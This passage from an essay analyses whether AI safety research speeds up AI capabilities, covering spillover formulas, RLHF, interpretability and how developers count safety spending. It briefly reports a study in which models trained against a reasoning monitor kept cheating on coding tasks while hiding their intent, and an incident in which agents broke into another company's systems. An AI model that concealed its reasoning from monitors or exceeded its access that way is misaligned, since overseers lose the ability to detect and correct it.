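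Suppose that each step is worth 10 and the harm is 14. Technology A has advanced one step and turned out to be harmful, so using it leaves society 4 worse off. Another step would make it worth 20 − 14 = 6. Technology B has not advanced yet and has a 40 percent chance of being harmful. Its first step would be worth 10 − 0.4 × 14 = 4.4 on average. More than half of the scientists should then work on A, even though it is known to be harmful. If B's chance of being harmful were only 20 percent, its first step would be worth 7.2 on average, and more than half should work on B. The two steps are worth the same when B's chance of being harmful is about 29 percent.

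Gans calls this doubling down. It works because an advance adds benefits without adding harm. If the harm from using A grew in proportion to its quality, the second step would turn a loss of 4 into a loss of 8. Gans notes that the more complex trade-offs disappear in that case. AI is probably closer to that case, since a more capable system can usually do more damage.

In the model, a ban on research is the worst of four ways to deal with a harmful technology, because the existing harmful version stays in use. A ban on adoption is better, a tax is at least as good as a ban on adoption, and liability for actual harm is at least as good as a tax. Liability leads users and developers to take uncertain harms into account before anyone knows whether they will occur. But this ranking applies to moderate harm, and the case for bans is stronger if the harm exceeds even the benefits of an advanced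 technology.

### Where the parallel with AI fails

Clean technology replaces dirty technology. Better solar power, for example, reduces the demand for coal. Monitoring software does not replace the AI model it monitors, and may well make the model more attractive to customers. It is more like what Dechezleprêtre and colleagues call "grey" inventions, which make fossil-fuel technology more efficient. An efficient petrol engine emits less per kilometre, but it also makes driving cheaper and the switch to electric cars less urgent.

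This difference also weakens the argument for temporary support. Once electric cars sell well, carmakers have their own reasons to keep improving them. AI developers have their own reasons to fund safety research only when it helps them sell products or avoid trouble, so work on dangers that customers never notice may need outside money indefinitely.

Taxes and liability are also harder to apply to AI. A government can tax carbon by measuring how much fuel people burn, but it has no comparable way to measure how much a company adds to the hazard from AI. Courts can make a developer pay for an accident, but no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people. Gans allows for a milder form of this problem by limiting penalties to the surplus that a technology generates.

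His main model also assumes that people learn whether a technology is harmful by using it. If they start with a 40 percent chance that it is harmful, and half of the economy uses it without incident, the chance falls to 25 percent. That may be a sensible way to learn about biased hiring software, but it would be a poor guide to systems that become dangerous only when they are much more capable. For these reasons, a safety funder can't assume that other policies will prevent harmful uses of the capabilities that spill over.

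### The break-even spillover rate

How large would spillovers have to be for a typical safety grant to do more harm than good? Suppose for now that capability progress matters only through its effect on hazard. The one-line formula for a grant then gives the answer when the direct gain equals the spillover loss:

p × ε = χ × η / k

χ* = p × ε × k / η = 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 / 0.5 = 8

With these illustrative values, a unit of safety research would have to advance capabilities as much as eight units of capability research to cancel out its own safety benefit. That would be very surprising for safety research as a whole. One unit of safety research therefore offsets eight units of capability research. In percentages, a 1 percent increase in capability research cancels out a 1.25 percent increase in safety research. The break-even point does not depend on additionality.

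The margin depends heavily on the other terms, however. The following table keeps k at 10 and makes the other assumptions more pessimistic.

| Assumption | p | ε | η | Break-even χ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative values | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Hazard responds more to capability research | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Developers cancel most of the safety gain | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Safety research has weaker returns | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
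| All three pessimistic assumptions | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 |

Someone who holds all three pessimistic views would conclude that safety funding has no net effect at a χ of 0.2, the rate that Gan and the AI Futures Project both assume. If pass-through is zero, any capability spillover makes a grant harmful. The break-even rate also falls if there is little capability research to compare with. Under the compute minimums that the AI Futures Project proposes, spillovers would already account for half of the capability effort, and the break-even rate for one more project would be only about 0.32.

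A project that produces a breakthrough can have a χ above even 8. When k is 10, 1 percent of capability research equals 10 percent of safety research. A project that uses 1 percent of safety research and yields a technique worth 1 percent more capability research therefore has a χ of 10. It lowers hazard by 0.4 percent through its contribution to safety but raises it by 0.5 percent through capabilities, which leaves the world slightly worse off.

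This calculation assumes that the project has only an average effect on safety. A technique that was important for capabilities might be important for safety too, and if it lowered hazard by 2 percent, the project would be well worth funding despite the spillover. The calculation should also count only the progress that would not have happened otherwise. If capability researchers would have found the technique a year later, the spillover is a head start of one year.

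Such a project would be easy to miss in an average. If 99 equally large projects have a χ of 0.1 and one has a χ of 10, the average is about 0.2, but that one project accounts for half of all the spillovers. Funders rarely know in advance which project it will be. A proposal with a 5 percent chance of a χ of 10, and otherwise no spillover, has an expected χ of 0.5, far below the break-even rate. It makes sense to fund it and then think carefully about publication if the unlikely result occurs.

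### The value of capability progress

The break-even rate so far is based on the assumption that capability progress only adds danger. People disagree about whether it does net harm, and how much.

People who count acceleration as a harm worry that dangerous systems will arrive before anyone knows how to control them. In Gan's model, some of the hazard builds up with each month developers spend at a given capability level, and some comes with each step up. Faster progress shortens the time spent at each level but doesn't change the danger of each step. Acceleration is harmful mainly because it leaves less time for safety knowledge to accumulate before the more dangerous steps.

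The amount of time at stake may be small. With k at 10 and χ at 0.2, all existing safety research together advances capabilities by the same amount as a 2 percent increase in capability research. Gan assumes that the pace of progress rises with the square root of the compute for capability research, so a 2 percent increase would speed up progress by about 1 percent. In his reference scenario, which lasts 18 months, the final milestone would arrive roughly three days earlier. If these numbers are anywhere near right, giving up a whole area of safety research to avoid its spillovers would be a very bad trade. But they could be wrong, and one influential technique could speed up progress by much more than the average one does.

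Others count the benefits of capability progress, such as new medicines and cheaper services. Let B be the benefit of 1 percent more capability research, and express it as the percentage rise in hazard that people would accept in return. The value of the spillover then depends on B − η, and the break-even rate becomes

χ* = p × ε × k / (η − B)

If B is 0.25, the break-even rate doubles to 16. If B is 0.5 or more, there is no break-even rate, and capability spillovers are a reason to fund safety research, as spillovers are in most other fields.

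Much of the disagreement about B is about the level of hazard, so two people could agree on every elasticity in the formula and still disagree about whether spillovers are good or bad. If the hazard is 1 percent a month and η is 0.5, then a 1 percent increase in capability research raises the chance of a serious harm within a year by about 1 in 1,900. That is a large risk to take for a little more progress if the harm could be human extinction. If the hazard is a hundred times lower, the added risk is about 1 in 170,000, and many people would gladly accept it for better medicine.

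Another argument for acceleration is that more capable systems are safer because they make fewer mistakes. This is plausible for harms such as car crashes or faulty medical advice. It is less convincing for systems that pursue harmful aims, because those aims pose little danger while the system is too weak to carry them out. The danger from such aims depends on how safe the system is by the time it can do serious harm, and reaching that point sooner does not help.

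Even people who agree that acceleration is harmful disagree about how to choose projects. Some safety researchers want to avoid any measurable gain in general capabilities. They argue that researchers, especially at companies that reward capability progress, too easily convince themselves that a project's safety benefits justify its side effects. Outsiders can at least check the results of a test for general capability gains. Opponents reply that such a rule would exclude much of the most practical work, because methods that make systems more reliable or truthful usually make them more useful too.

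Judging projects by the ratio of safety gains to capability gains is more flexible than a ban, but it can still lead to poor choices. Suppose one project lowers hazard by 0.1 percent and has no spillovers. Another costs the same, but its safety gains lower hazard by 1 percent while its capability gains raise it by 0.1 percent. The first project has the better ratio, since its ratio is infinite and the second's is 10. But the second lowers hazard nine times as much on balance, so a funder short of money should choose it.

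Comparing projects by their ratio of safety benefit to capabilities harm makes more sense when money is plentiful and the limit is how much acceleration funders will tolerate. Ten smaller projects might each lower hazard by 0.2 percent through safety and raise it by 0.01 percent through capabilities, a ratio of 20. Together they would cause as much acceleration as the single project with a ratio of 10, but lower hazard about twice as much.

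## How safety research advances capabilities, and the reverse

A funder can use a break-even rate to judge how much capability spillover would be too much, but nobody has measured the actual spillover, χ, for a whole area of safety research. In some well-documented cases, capability researchers or product teams used something that safety researchers had developed, but people have long argued about how much difference this made.

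Safety research can speed up capabilities through at least five channels.

| Channel | What goes in | What comes out | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | A method or finding meant for safety | A better training method or model design | Good, because papers record what they build on |
| Revenue | A model that follows instructions more reliably | A product that sells, and money for more research | Good on sales, poor on how much extra research follows |
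| Earlier release | A fix for a fault that was holding up a product | The same product some months sooner | Mostly inference from developers' incentives |
| Tests as targets | An evaluation or a monitoring tool | A score that developers train their systems to raise | A few documented cases |
| People | Training and salaries for safety researchers | Skilled staff who move to capability work | Anecdotes |

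Capability researchers would probably have found most of these techniques eventually, so the harm is usually that capabilities advance sooner. If a technique makes capability progress r percent faster, and others would have found it T months later, it brings later systems forward by about r × T. For example, a technique that speeds up progress by 5 percent and arrives a year early brings them forward by 0.05 × 12 months, or 18 days. T is hard to estimate because nobody can observe when others would have found the technique if safety researchers hadn't.

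### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The usual example of a safety technique that became a commercial one is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model trained on web text continues a piece of text plausibly, which is different from answering a question well. Developers therefore usually begin by training it on good answers written by people. The model then produces several answers to the same prompt, and people choose the ones they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving every answer a score. In the standard version,

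probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A one-point lead means people should prefer A about 73 percent of the time, and a two-point lead means 88 percent. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Without the penalty, the model tends to find answers that score well but read badly, since the reward model only approximates what people like.

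In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) recounts and defends his part in developing reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He first wrote about the idea in 2015 and joined OpenAI in 2017, when most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical. He wanted to show that it worked so that safety researchers could move on to harder problems, such as supervising a system whose work people can't judge unaided. An early attempt with the language models of 2017 did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving started a larger team in 2018, and it finished its first language-model project in 2019. Others at OpenAI then made the method usable in the company's products.

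The commercial value of training with human feedback soon became obvious. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. For the largest model, the reinforcement learning took less than 2 percent of the compute used in the original training. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and UBS analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January.

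One critic, commenting on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, estimated that ChatGPT did as much for capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic credited RLHF with at least half of this effect. Christiano replied that people were mostly reacting to a free and convenient chat window, and to progress in the underlying models that they had not noticed before. He thought ordinary supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

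Their estimates were closer than the argument suggests. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which made an extra $10 billion an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano guessed that such an increase would bring advanced AI forward by one to two weeks, and that the ChatGPT release as a whole brought it forward by one to four weeks. The critic estimated eight to sixteen weeks, because the new money would go more directly towards advanced AI and there was some chance of a much worse race. If RLHF deserves half the credit, its share is four to eight weeks. Christiano's "wild" guess was that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, which included some early training of language models, brought advanced AI forward by a few days.

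The available comparisons do not settle the matter. Christiano had seen comparisons in which OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model, was modestly better than text-davinci-002, which was not. But OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 on answers that human reviewers rated highly, so these comparisons show what reinforcement learning adds to human feedback and provide little evidence about a world without human feedback. The two models may also have started from different data.

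The critic's best example was Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft put into Bing in early 2023, which became notorious for hostile replies. If Microsoft trained Sydney without RLHF, as outside observers guessed, then a large company needed RLHF to make a chatbot it could sell. Others in the discussion thought Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly, since it repeated itself more than older models that also lacked RLHF. Sydney could also search the web, which gave hostile users another way to manipulate it. Still, a company worried about its reputation cares more about a chatbot's worst replies than its average ones, and RLHF may have helped most with the worst. In that case, RLHF would have led to earlier releases as well as more revenue.

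Christiano is confident that companies would have developed RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. He points to John Schulman's group at OpenAI, which specialised in reinforcement learning and built ChatGPT. The critic objected that Schulman was also motivated by safety, and that independent teams at other companies would be better evidence. It seems plausible that safety research brought RLHF forward by a year or two. It would have sped up AI progress as a whole by much less, since the method was worth little until the underlying models were good enough to sell.

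Another commenter argued that the work on RLHF did no good if companies would have developed it anyway, and did harm if they would not have. Christiano answered that most research only makes things happen sooner, but that the timing still matters. A short head start, like low additionality, reduces both the safety benefit and the spillover. But Christiano concedes that the head start helped safety less than he had hoped. The more ambitious methods that build on RLHF only started working on models about a hundred times larger than he had expected, so safety researchers could have spent some of those years on something else.

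### Process supervision

A model can reach the right answer to a maths problem through faulty reasoning. Outcome supervision rewards only the final answer, whereas process supervision gives feedback on every step. Safety researchers like process supervision because it trains a model to reason in ways that people have checked, while a model rewarded only for results may learn any trick that produces them.

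*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, compared training a reward model on the individual steps of a solution with training it on final answers. The researchers collected about 800,000 human judgements of steps to train the first model. A language model then wrote 1,860 solutions to each test problem, and the reward model chose one. It chose a correct solution to 78.2 percent of the problems, compared with 72.4 percent for the model trained on final answers and 69.6 percent for a majority vote. The paper describes this as a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also performs better, so developers should want to adopt it without any pressure.

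The result looks like a large spillover, but its later influence is less clear. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published the training method of its reasoning model R1. R1 learned mostly from whether its final answers were correct, and DeepSeek listed process reward models, which judge individual reasoning steps, among its unsuccessful attempts. A single step in general reasoning is hard to define, and a model can learn to exploit a reward model of this kind. OpenAI has not published enough about its own reasoning models to show how much Lightman's work contributed to them.

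The head start was probably short anyway. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind had published a comparison of the two kinds of feedback six months earlier, in November 2022, so two large developers were already working on the idea. On easier problems, they found little difference in final answers, but process feedback led to far fewer errors in the reasoning, which is the benefit that matters more for safety.

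### Interpretability and new architectures

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal computations that produce a model's behaviour. One of its best-known findings is the induction head, a small component of a Transformer (the standard design for language models) that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts that the word that followed it will come next. Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic argued in 2022 that induction heads account for most of a Transformer's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

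In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used the research on induction heads to design a competitor to the Transformer. Transformers rely on attention, which compares every word with every other, so a text twice as long requires four times as many comparisons. State space models need less computation because they process a text in order and keep a running summary, but they were worse at language. To find out why, Fu and colleagues used two small tests from the induction heads research. In one, a model sees a string of letters containing a special marker, and when the marker appears again at the end, the model has to name the letter that followed it the first time. In the other, associative recall, the model sees pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3" and has to give the number paired with "a".

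Existing state space models did badly on these tests. Fu and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't remember a particular word or compare words across a text, and built a layer called H3 to do both. One part of H3 keeps track of the most recent words, and another can hold a value for the rest of the text. Multiplication controls what enters and leaves this longer memory. To learn the pair "a 2", the layer stores the 2 only because the previous symbol was "a", and releases it only when "a" comes up again.

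The next table gives the accuracy of small two-layer models on the tests and the perplexity of larger models on web text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

| Design | Marker test | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | not reported |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
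| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | not applicable |

H3 on its own almost closed the gap with the Transformer, which is good evidence that the interpretability finding pointed to a real weakness. The hybrid with two attention layers beat the Transformer by one point, which is the result people noticed. But an older state space model with the same two attention layers beat the Transformer by 0.8 points, so most of the hybrid's advantage came from adding attention, which did not require H3. Much of the paper's improvement in training speed came from a better way of running the calculation on graphics chips, which was unrelated to interpretability.

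A few months later, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) presented a design that uses no attention, in *Hyena Hierarchy*. They added harder versions of the recall tests, for example with a larger vocabulary, and used them to choose between designs. At 335 million parameters, the new design matched a Transformer's performance while using 20 percent less training compute. On texts of 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it ran a hundred times as fast as highly optimised attention.

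*The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* quotes Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, who report that work on induction heads was a core motivation for two capability papers and that the researchers involved confirmed this. These two papers are probably the clearest case of interpretability research leading to capability research.

If ordinary progress halves the compute needed for a given performance every eight months, a 20 percent saving is equivalent to about two and a half months of progress. That is an upper limit for Hyena, because it would have helped only developers who adopted it, and only if the saving held for much larger models. The language models that Poli and colleagues trained had fewer than a billion parameters, and leading open models such as Llama kept using attention. Both research groups also had other leads, since H3 draws on earlier attempts to reduce the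 compute that attention requires, and associative recall was already an established test. Without the work on induction heads, the groups might have needed some extra months to find the same weakness.

The method of testing may be the more lasting spillover. *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (2024) turned the approach into a general procedure for screening new designs on six small tasks, including recall from noisy text and selective copying, before researchers pay for large training runs. Mamba, a state space model from late 2023 that became far more popular than H3, was also tested on induction heads and selective copying. AI21 Labs combined Mamba layers with attention in its Jamba models in 2024. By then the work was many steps removed from safety research, and many people with no interest in safety had contributed along the way.

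H3 and Hyena show that interpretability research has had some spillover into capabilities, though neither became the best language model of its day. Sceptics have often challenged critics of interpretability to name one state-of-the-art model that owes its accuracy to such research, and these two do not quite qualify.

### More recent uses of interpretability

Developers have since begun to use interpretability in training. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues, working with Anthropic, looked for directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as flattery or a tendency to make things up. They then added the direction for an unwanted trait while training the model on data that would normally have instilled it. Because the added direction already pushed the model toward the trait, training changed the model less, and the trait was weaker than it would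 otherwise have been once the researchers removed the push. The model's general ability suffered little. The researchers could also use the directions to find the training examples most likely to instill unwanted traits.

This research is dual-use, but fairly mildly so. Customers dislike flattery and invented facts, so a cheap way to prevent both makes a product more valuable, but it doesn't obviously make the next model more intelligent. Developers are open about the commercial benefits. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that the company would try to use interpretability for commercial advantage, especially in industries where customers need explanations for decisions. He encouraged competitors who disliked this to invest in interpretability too.

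In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey interpretability research and ask whether understanding models makes them safer. They cover steering, editing a model's knowledge, and intervening in training. Their discussion of risks has headings for false confidence, failure in deployment, malicious use and the opportunity cost of the research, but not for faster capability progress, which was among the main worries about interpretability a few years earlier.

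### Tests and people

A good safety test defines a problem precisely and makes progress on it visible, which is also what capability researchers need. OpenAI developed MLE-bench (2024), a set of 75 machine learning competitions, to track whether AI systems were becoming able to do AI research by themselves. Teams that build AI agents soon began to compete for the top of its public ranking. The benchmark probably sped up capability research only slightly, because the competitions were already public and other groups were assembling similar tests. But such a test gives capability researchers a target in the same area that safety researchers were worried about.

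Developers can also use monitoring tools as training targets. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to check another's written reasoning for signs of cheating on programming tasks. When they also penalised the second model for reasoning that looked like cheating, a small amount of this training made it more capable and better behaved. With more training, it kept cheating but stopped writing down its intention to do so. A developer that trains too much against a monitor therefore gets a short-lived capability gain and can no longer rely on the monitor to detect cheating.

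The movement of people is harder to trace, though some cases are well known. Several of Anthropic's founders had worked on safety at OpenAI, and Anthropic now trains some of the most capable models in the world. In 2025, former employees of Epoch AI, a research institute with funding from safety-minded donors, founded Mechanize, which builds training environments meant to help automate all work. Christiano thinks the strongest criticism of safety researchers' record at OpenAI is that some of them helped train large language models, and that RLHF matters much less. Those researchers were advancing capabilities on purpose, so this was not an accidental spillover.

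A rough calculation shows that this channel could matter. Suppose a programme trains 100 people who would otherwise not have worked on safety. Eighty stay in safety and twenty join capability teams, ten of whom would have done so anyway. If they are all equally productive, the programme adds ten capability researchers for every eighty safety researchers, which contributes 0.125 to χ. That is more than half of the 0.2 that Gan and the AI Futures Project assume for all channels together. No one seems to have published real figures to replace these invented ones, although the programmes could collect them by asking former participants where they work.

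### What safety research gains from capabilities

Capabilities research can also improve safety, and Hendrycks and Mazeika give several examples. Training a model on large amounts of general data before a specific task makes it more robust and easier to monitor, as well as more accurate. A system that understands the world better is less likely to cause damage by accident, and one that plans further ahead may avoid steps that it can't reverse. They add that each of these abilities could make a system more dangerous.

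Safety researchers also study capable models and use them as tools. It is difficult to study deception in a model too weak to deceive anyone, or to test safeguards against a model too weak to get around them. Stronger models can grade answers, sort data and write test cases, and may eventually carry out whole safety projects. Some developers conclude that safety research needs access to the most capable systems. In 2023, Anthropic gave this as a major reason for its existence. That year Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, though he added that safety should progress faster relative to capabilities.

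*Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI*, a 2026 analysis, tested this claim on 521 papers and blog posts about AI safety, nearly all from 2019 to 2025. An AI model was able to score 477 of them on how much their main result depended on frontier models (the most capable models at the time).

| Group of works | Frontier model not needed | Stronger models helped | Frontier model necessary |
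|---|---|---|---|
| All 477 | 64.4% | 32.9% | 2.7% |
| Most cited quarter | 44.8% | 47.9% | 7.3% |
| Works from frontier developers | 47.3% | 46.6% | 6.1% |

Areas of safety research differ widely in how much they depend on frontier models. All 43 theoretical works and 86.5 percent of the works on interpretability neither needed a frontier model nor gained much from one. Stronger models helped with 62.5 percent of the works on evaluations. Control and monitoring had the largest share of works that strictly needed a frontier model, at 8.9 percent.

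The scores are rough. When the analyst labelled ten works by hand, the AI model agreed on only five. The other five differed by one level, and none of these disagreements concerned frontier models. With instructions that deliberately favoured the developers' view, the model still put only 5 percent of a sample in the last column. The data also leave out unpublished work inside the companies, where the need for frontier models is probably greatest.

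A more serious limitation is that the analysis counts a result as independent of the frontier even when it depended on earlier capability progress. For example, a safety researcher in 2025 could use a model that was no longer at the frontier but would have been the best in the world two years before. The share of works that gained little from stronger models fell from 88 percent in 2019–2022 to 61 percent in 2023, then stayed about level. The analyst suggests that the arrival of chat models explains the change. If so, RLHF, which spilled over from safety to capabilities, has in turn given safety researchers many of their present research subjects.

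The figures therefore suggest that most safety researchers can work somewhat behind the frontier, and that a pause at the frontier would leave them with plenty to do, though it would slow work on evaluations and control more than work on theory. The figures do not show that safety research would have done as well with the models of 2019.

Even where stronger models help safety research, it doesn't follow that safety researchers should build them. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that many important safety problems are neglected, while capability research is not, so safety researchers can let others improve the models and study the results. They are also sceptical of companies that say they must race ahead because their motives are the purest. A company can't easily count on keeping a lead over the whole field, and the same resources might do more good in safety research. A company with its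 own frontier model can still study it before release and change how it is trained, which outsiders usually can't. That is a good reason to give outside researchers early access, which costs far less than setting up another frontier developer.

### Avoiding, accepting or withholding spillovers

Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety researchers to keep capability gains as small as they can. They advise measuring how much a method advances a specific safety goal and, separately, whether it improves general performance. They also suggest splitting mixed goals into parts. Truthfulness, for example, combines accuracy, calibration (being as confident as one is accurate) and honesty (saying what one believes). Safety researchers should work on the last two, because accuracy is a capability. Training a model on people's preferences across all tasks mostly makes it smarter, because people prefer smart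 models. Training it on basic human values would have fewer side effects on capabilities.

Christiano thinks this gives up too much. Safety researchers are a small part of the field and are not trying to speed it up, so he expects their accidental contribution to be a small part of total progress. In his view, making AI less useful to slow it down is like opposing improvements to the tax code so that people will hate taxes more.

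He also argues that delay can backfire. If companies hold back a method such as RLHF, people underestimate what AI can do and invest less, then catch up quickly when they find out. He would prefer dangerous systems to cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion, because that leaves less room for a sudden increase in spending. He expects most useful safety work to happen when researchers have systems that are close to being dangerous, so time gained earlier is less valuable. Critics answer that people could use the warning to slow down, and that a race between large companies makes regulation harder.

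The case for accepting spillovers looks stronger than the case for avoiding them, but only if they are small. By the critic's estimate, RLHF alone shortened AI timelines by one or two months, and a few more cases like it would add up.

A third option is to do the research but restrict who sees it. Supporters of this option worry most about interpretability research. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* describes a possible future model that can explain its own neurons and write code well enough to improve itself rapidly. Under one proposed rule, a project is dangerous if it clarifies how a model works without providing a reliable way to change it. The work on induction heads would probably have counted as dangerous under this rule.

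Keeping a working safety method secret forgoes much of its benefit, because other developers can't adopt it. For example, if three developers each contribute a third of the total hazard and the method halves a developer's contribution, total hazard falls by a sixth when one developer uses it and by half when all three do. The capability spillover from publishing would have to raise the remaining hazard by two-thirds to cancel the benefit of wider adoption, far more than even the critics of RLHF claim for a single technique.

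The balance is different for a finding that explains something about models in general but that no developer can yet use to make them safer. Publishing it has little immediate safety benefit, and the main benefit is that other safety researchers can check it and build on it. Sharing it with them first would keep much of that benefit. However, outsiders could no longer examine the claims, and researchers would have to guess in advance which findings capability researchers will want. In early 2022, few people could have predicted that a paper on how Transformers copy words would help someone design a replacement for them.

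## How dual-use research is counted

Researchers at Anthropic studied induction heads to understand language models, and others used their findings to design new models. Anyone measuring how much of Anthropic's research is safety research has to decide how to classify that work. The decision changes two terms in the one-line formula, the grant size (g) and the research ratio (k), because both have existing safety research in the denominator.

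### Three counting rules

Suppose a laboratory spends 4 percent of its research budget on pure safety research, 12 percent on dual-use research and 84 percent on pure capability research. Its safety share is between 4 and 16 percent, depending on how one counts the dual-use work.

A main-purpose rule counts each project entirely as safety or entirely as capabilities, depending on the main reason for doing it. The laboratory's safety share is 16 percent if it does all its dual-use work mainly for safety, and 4 percent if it does all of it mainly for capabilities. The rule is simple, but describing a project's aims slightly differently can move the whole project from one category to the other.

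A fractional rule counts part of each dual-use project as safety research. If half of the dual-use work counts, the share is 4 + 6 = 10 percent. Small differences in how projects are described matter less under this rule, but someone has to choose the fraction. Staff time is a reasonable guide when a team spends two days a week on safety tests and three on training, but it doesn't help when a single experiment serves both aims.

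A counterfactual rule counts only research that the laboratory would not have done for commercial reasons. If it would have done 10 of the 12 points anyway because customers want reliable models, only 2 points count and the share is 6 percent. Strictly, the rule should also apply to the pure safety research, since a company might do some of it to avoid lawsuits. As with additionality, nobody can observe what would otherwise have happened.

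The best rule depends on what the count is for. The counterfactual rule suits a company that wants credit for giving up profits to make its systems safer. But a funder estimating g should include commercially motivated research, because it also adds to safety knowledge and may already have produced the easiest discoveries.

The funder has to use the same counting rule throughout, whichever it chooses. Suppose a grant pays for research worth 1 percent of the laboratory's budget. That is 6.25 percent of existing safety research under a wide count, where the safety share is 16 percent, and 16.7 percent under a narrow count, where the share is 6 percent. With a safety elasticity of 0.5, and ignoring the other terms, the same grant seems to reduce hazard by 3.1 percent under the wide count and 8.3 percent under the narrow one. The elasticity has to be 2.7 times as high under the wide count to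 give the same reduction.

### Research budgets and climate aid

Government statisticians have dealt with this problem for decades. Under the OECD's Frascati Manual, the international standard for research statistics, governments classify their research budgets by primary objective. If a government develops an aircraft mainly for military reasons, the whole sum counts as defence research, even if the government also hopes to help civil aviation. Weather research counts as civilian even if a defence ministry pays for it. They count staff, however, by the share of time spent on research, so an academic who spends 30 percent of her time on research counts as 0.3 of a full-time researcher.

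The budget rule classifies research by its aim, so a project stays in the same category when somebody finds another use for it. Christiano's early work on RLHF therefore still counts as safety research, no matter how many products now depend on it. Statistics compiled this way measure how much effort went into improving safety, but they leave out capability spillovers.

The OECD's markers for climate aid come closer to a counterfactual rule. Donor countries mark a project "principal" if they would not have funded it without its climate objective. They mark it "significant" if climate is a stated aim but not the main reason for the project. For example, a solar farm might be principal and a rural road with extra flood drainage significant.

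A marker applies to a whole project and does not record how much of the money is for climate work, so countries choose their own percentages when they report climate finance to the United Nations. The European Commission counts 40 percent of the money in projects marked significant, and Germany has counted 50 percent. If the imaginary laboratory marked all its dual-use work as significant for safety, its safety share would be 8.8 percent by the Commission's method and 10 percent by Germany's.

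Donors also mark their own projects. Michaelowa and Michaelowa (2011) compared the markers with the project descriptions and found that many projects donors had labelled as climate aid had little visible connection to the climate. They argued that domestic politics influenced these errors. AI developers that report their own safety shares have a similar interest in looking good.

### What developers report

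In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers publish figures on how they divide their compute. In a sample week, about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research went to safety, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The share was 12 percent for research that AI carried out. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) dates the week to 13–20 July and gives alignment, interpretability and evaluation as examples of safety work.

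Anthropic counted compute as capability compute when it advanced safety and capability equally. This amounts to a main-purpose rule that assigns ties to capability, and it makes the estimate conservative. Under this rule, a laboratory whose dual-use work was all evenly balanced would report only its pure safety research as safety work, which is 4 percent in the example above. How much the rule lowered Anthropic's figure depends on how much of its work was evenly balanced.

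One week is a short period for such an estimate, and Gan notes that the estimate relied on best-effort labels. Large training runs can also change the safety share substantially. Suppose research used 100 units of compute that week, including 40 for one training run and 6 for safety. If the run had ended a week earlier and its 40 units had gone to customers, the safety share would have been 10 percent instead of 6, even though the amount of safety research was the same.

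Measuring safety research by compute also leaves out much of its cost. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's warning that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power. A team of theorists might make up a tenth of a company's research staff but use almost none of its compute.

Outsiders can't check the 6 percent against Anthropic's financial statements. In October 2026 the company filed a registration statement, the document that American companies publish before selling shares to the public. Anthropic runs its compute as one pool and, in the filing's words as quoted by Gan, assesses it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

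The filing allows a rough conversion into dollars. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If 6 percent of that went to safety, the cost was about $356 million, or 4 percent of the company's total compute bill. The result could be well off, because the sample week may have been unusual and some internal use is not research.

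Anthropic may have spent about as much on compute for safety in six months as the funder Coefficient Giving committed in all of 2025. Coefficient Giving's total includes work that Anthropic's estimate may leave out, such as training new researchers, while Anthropic's estimate excludes salaries. Adding such figures into a worldwide total also risks counting the same money twice. For example, when Resolution passes part of its grant to another group, both organisations may report it.

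OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that documented workweeks in safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September 2026. The increase came from new hires and from existing researchers who moved into the area. Growth was faster after the Hugging Face incident in July, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. But the safety share of staff time rose only if research as a whole grew by less than 77 percent. A researcher counted as moving into safety may also be doing much the same work as before in a renamed team.

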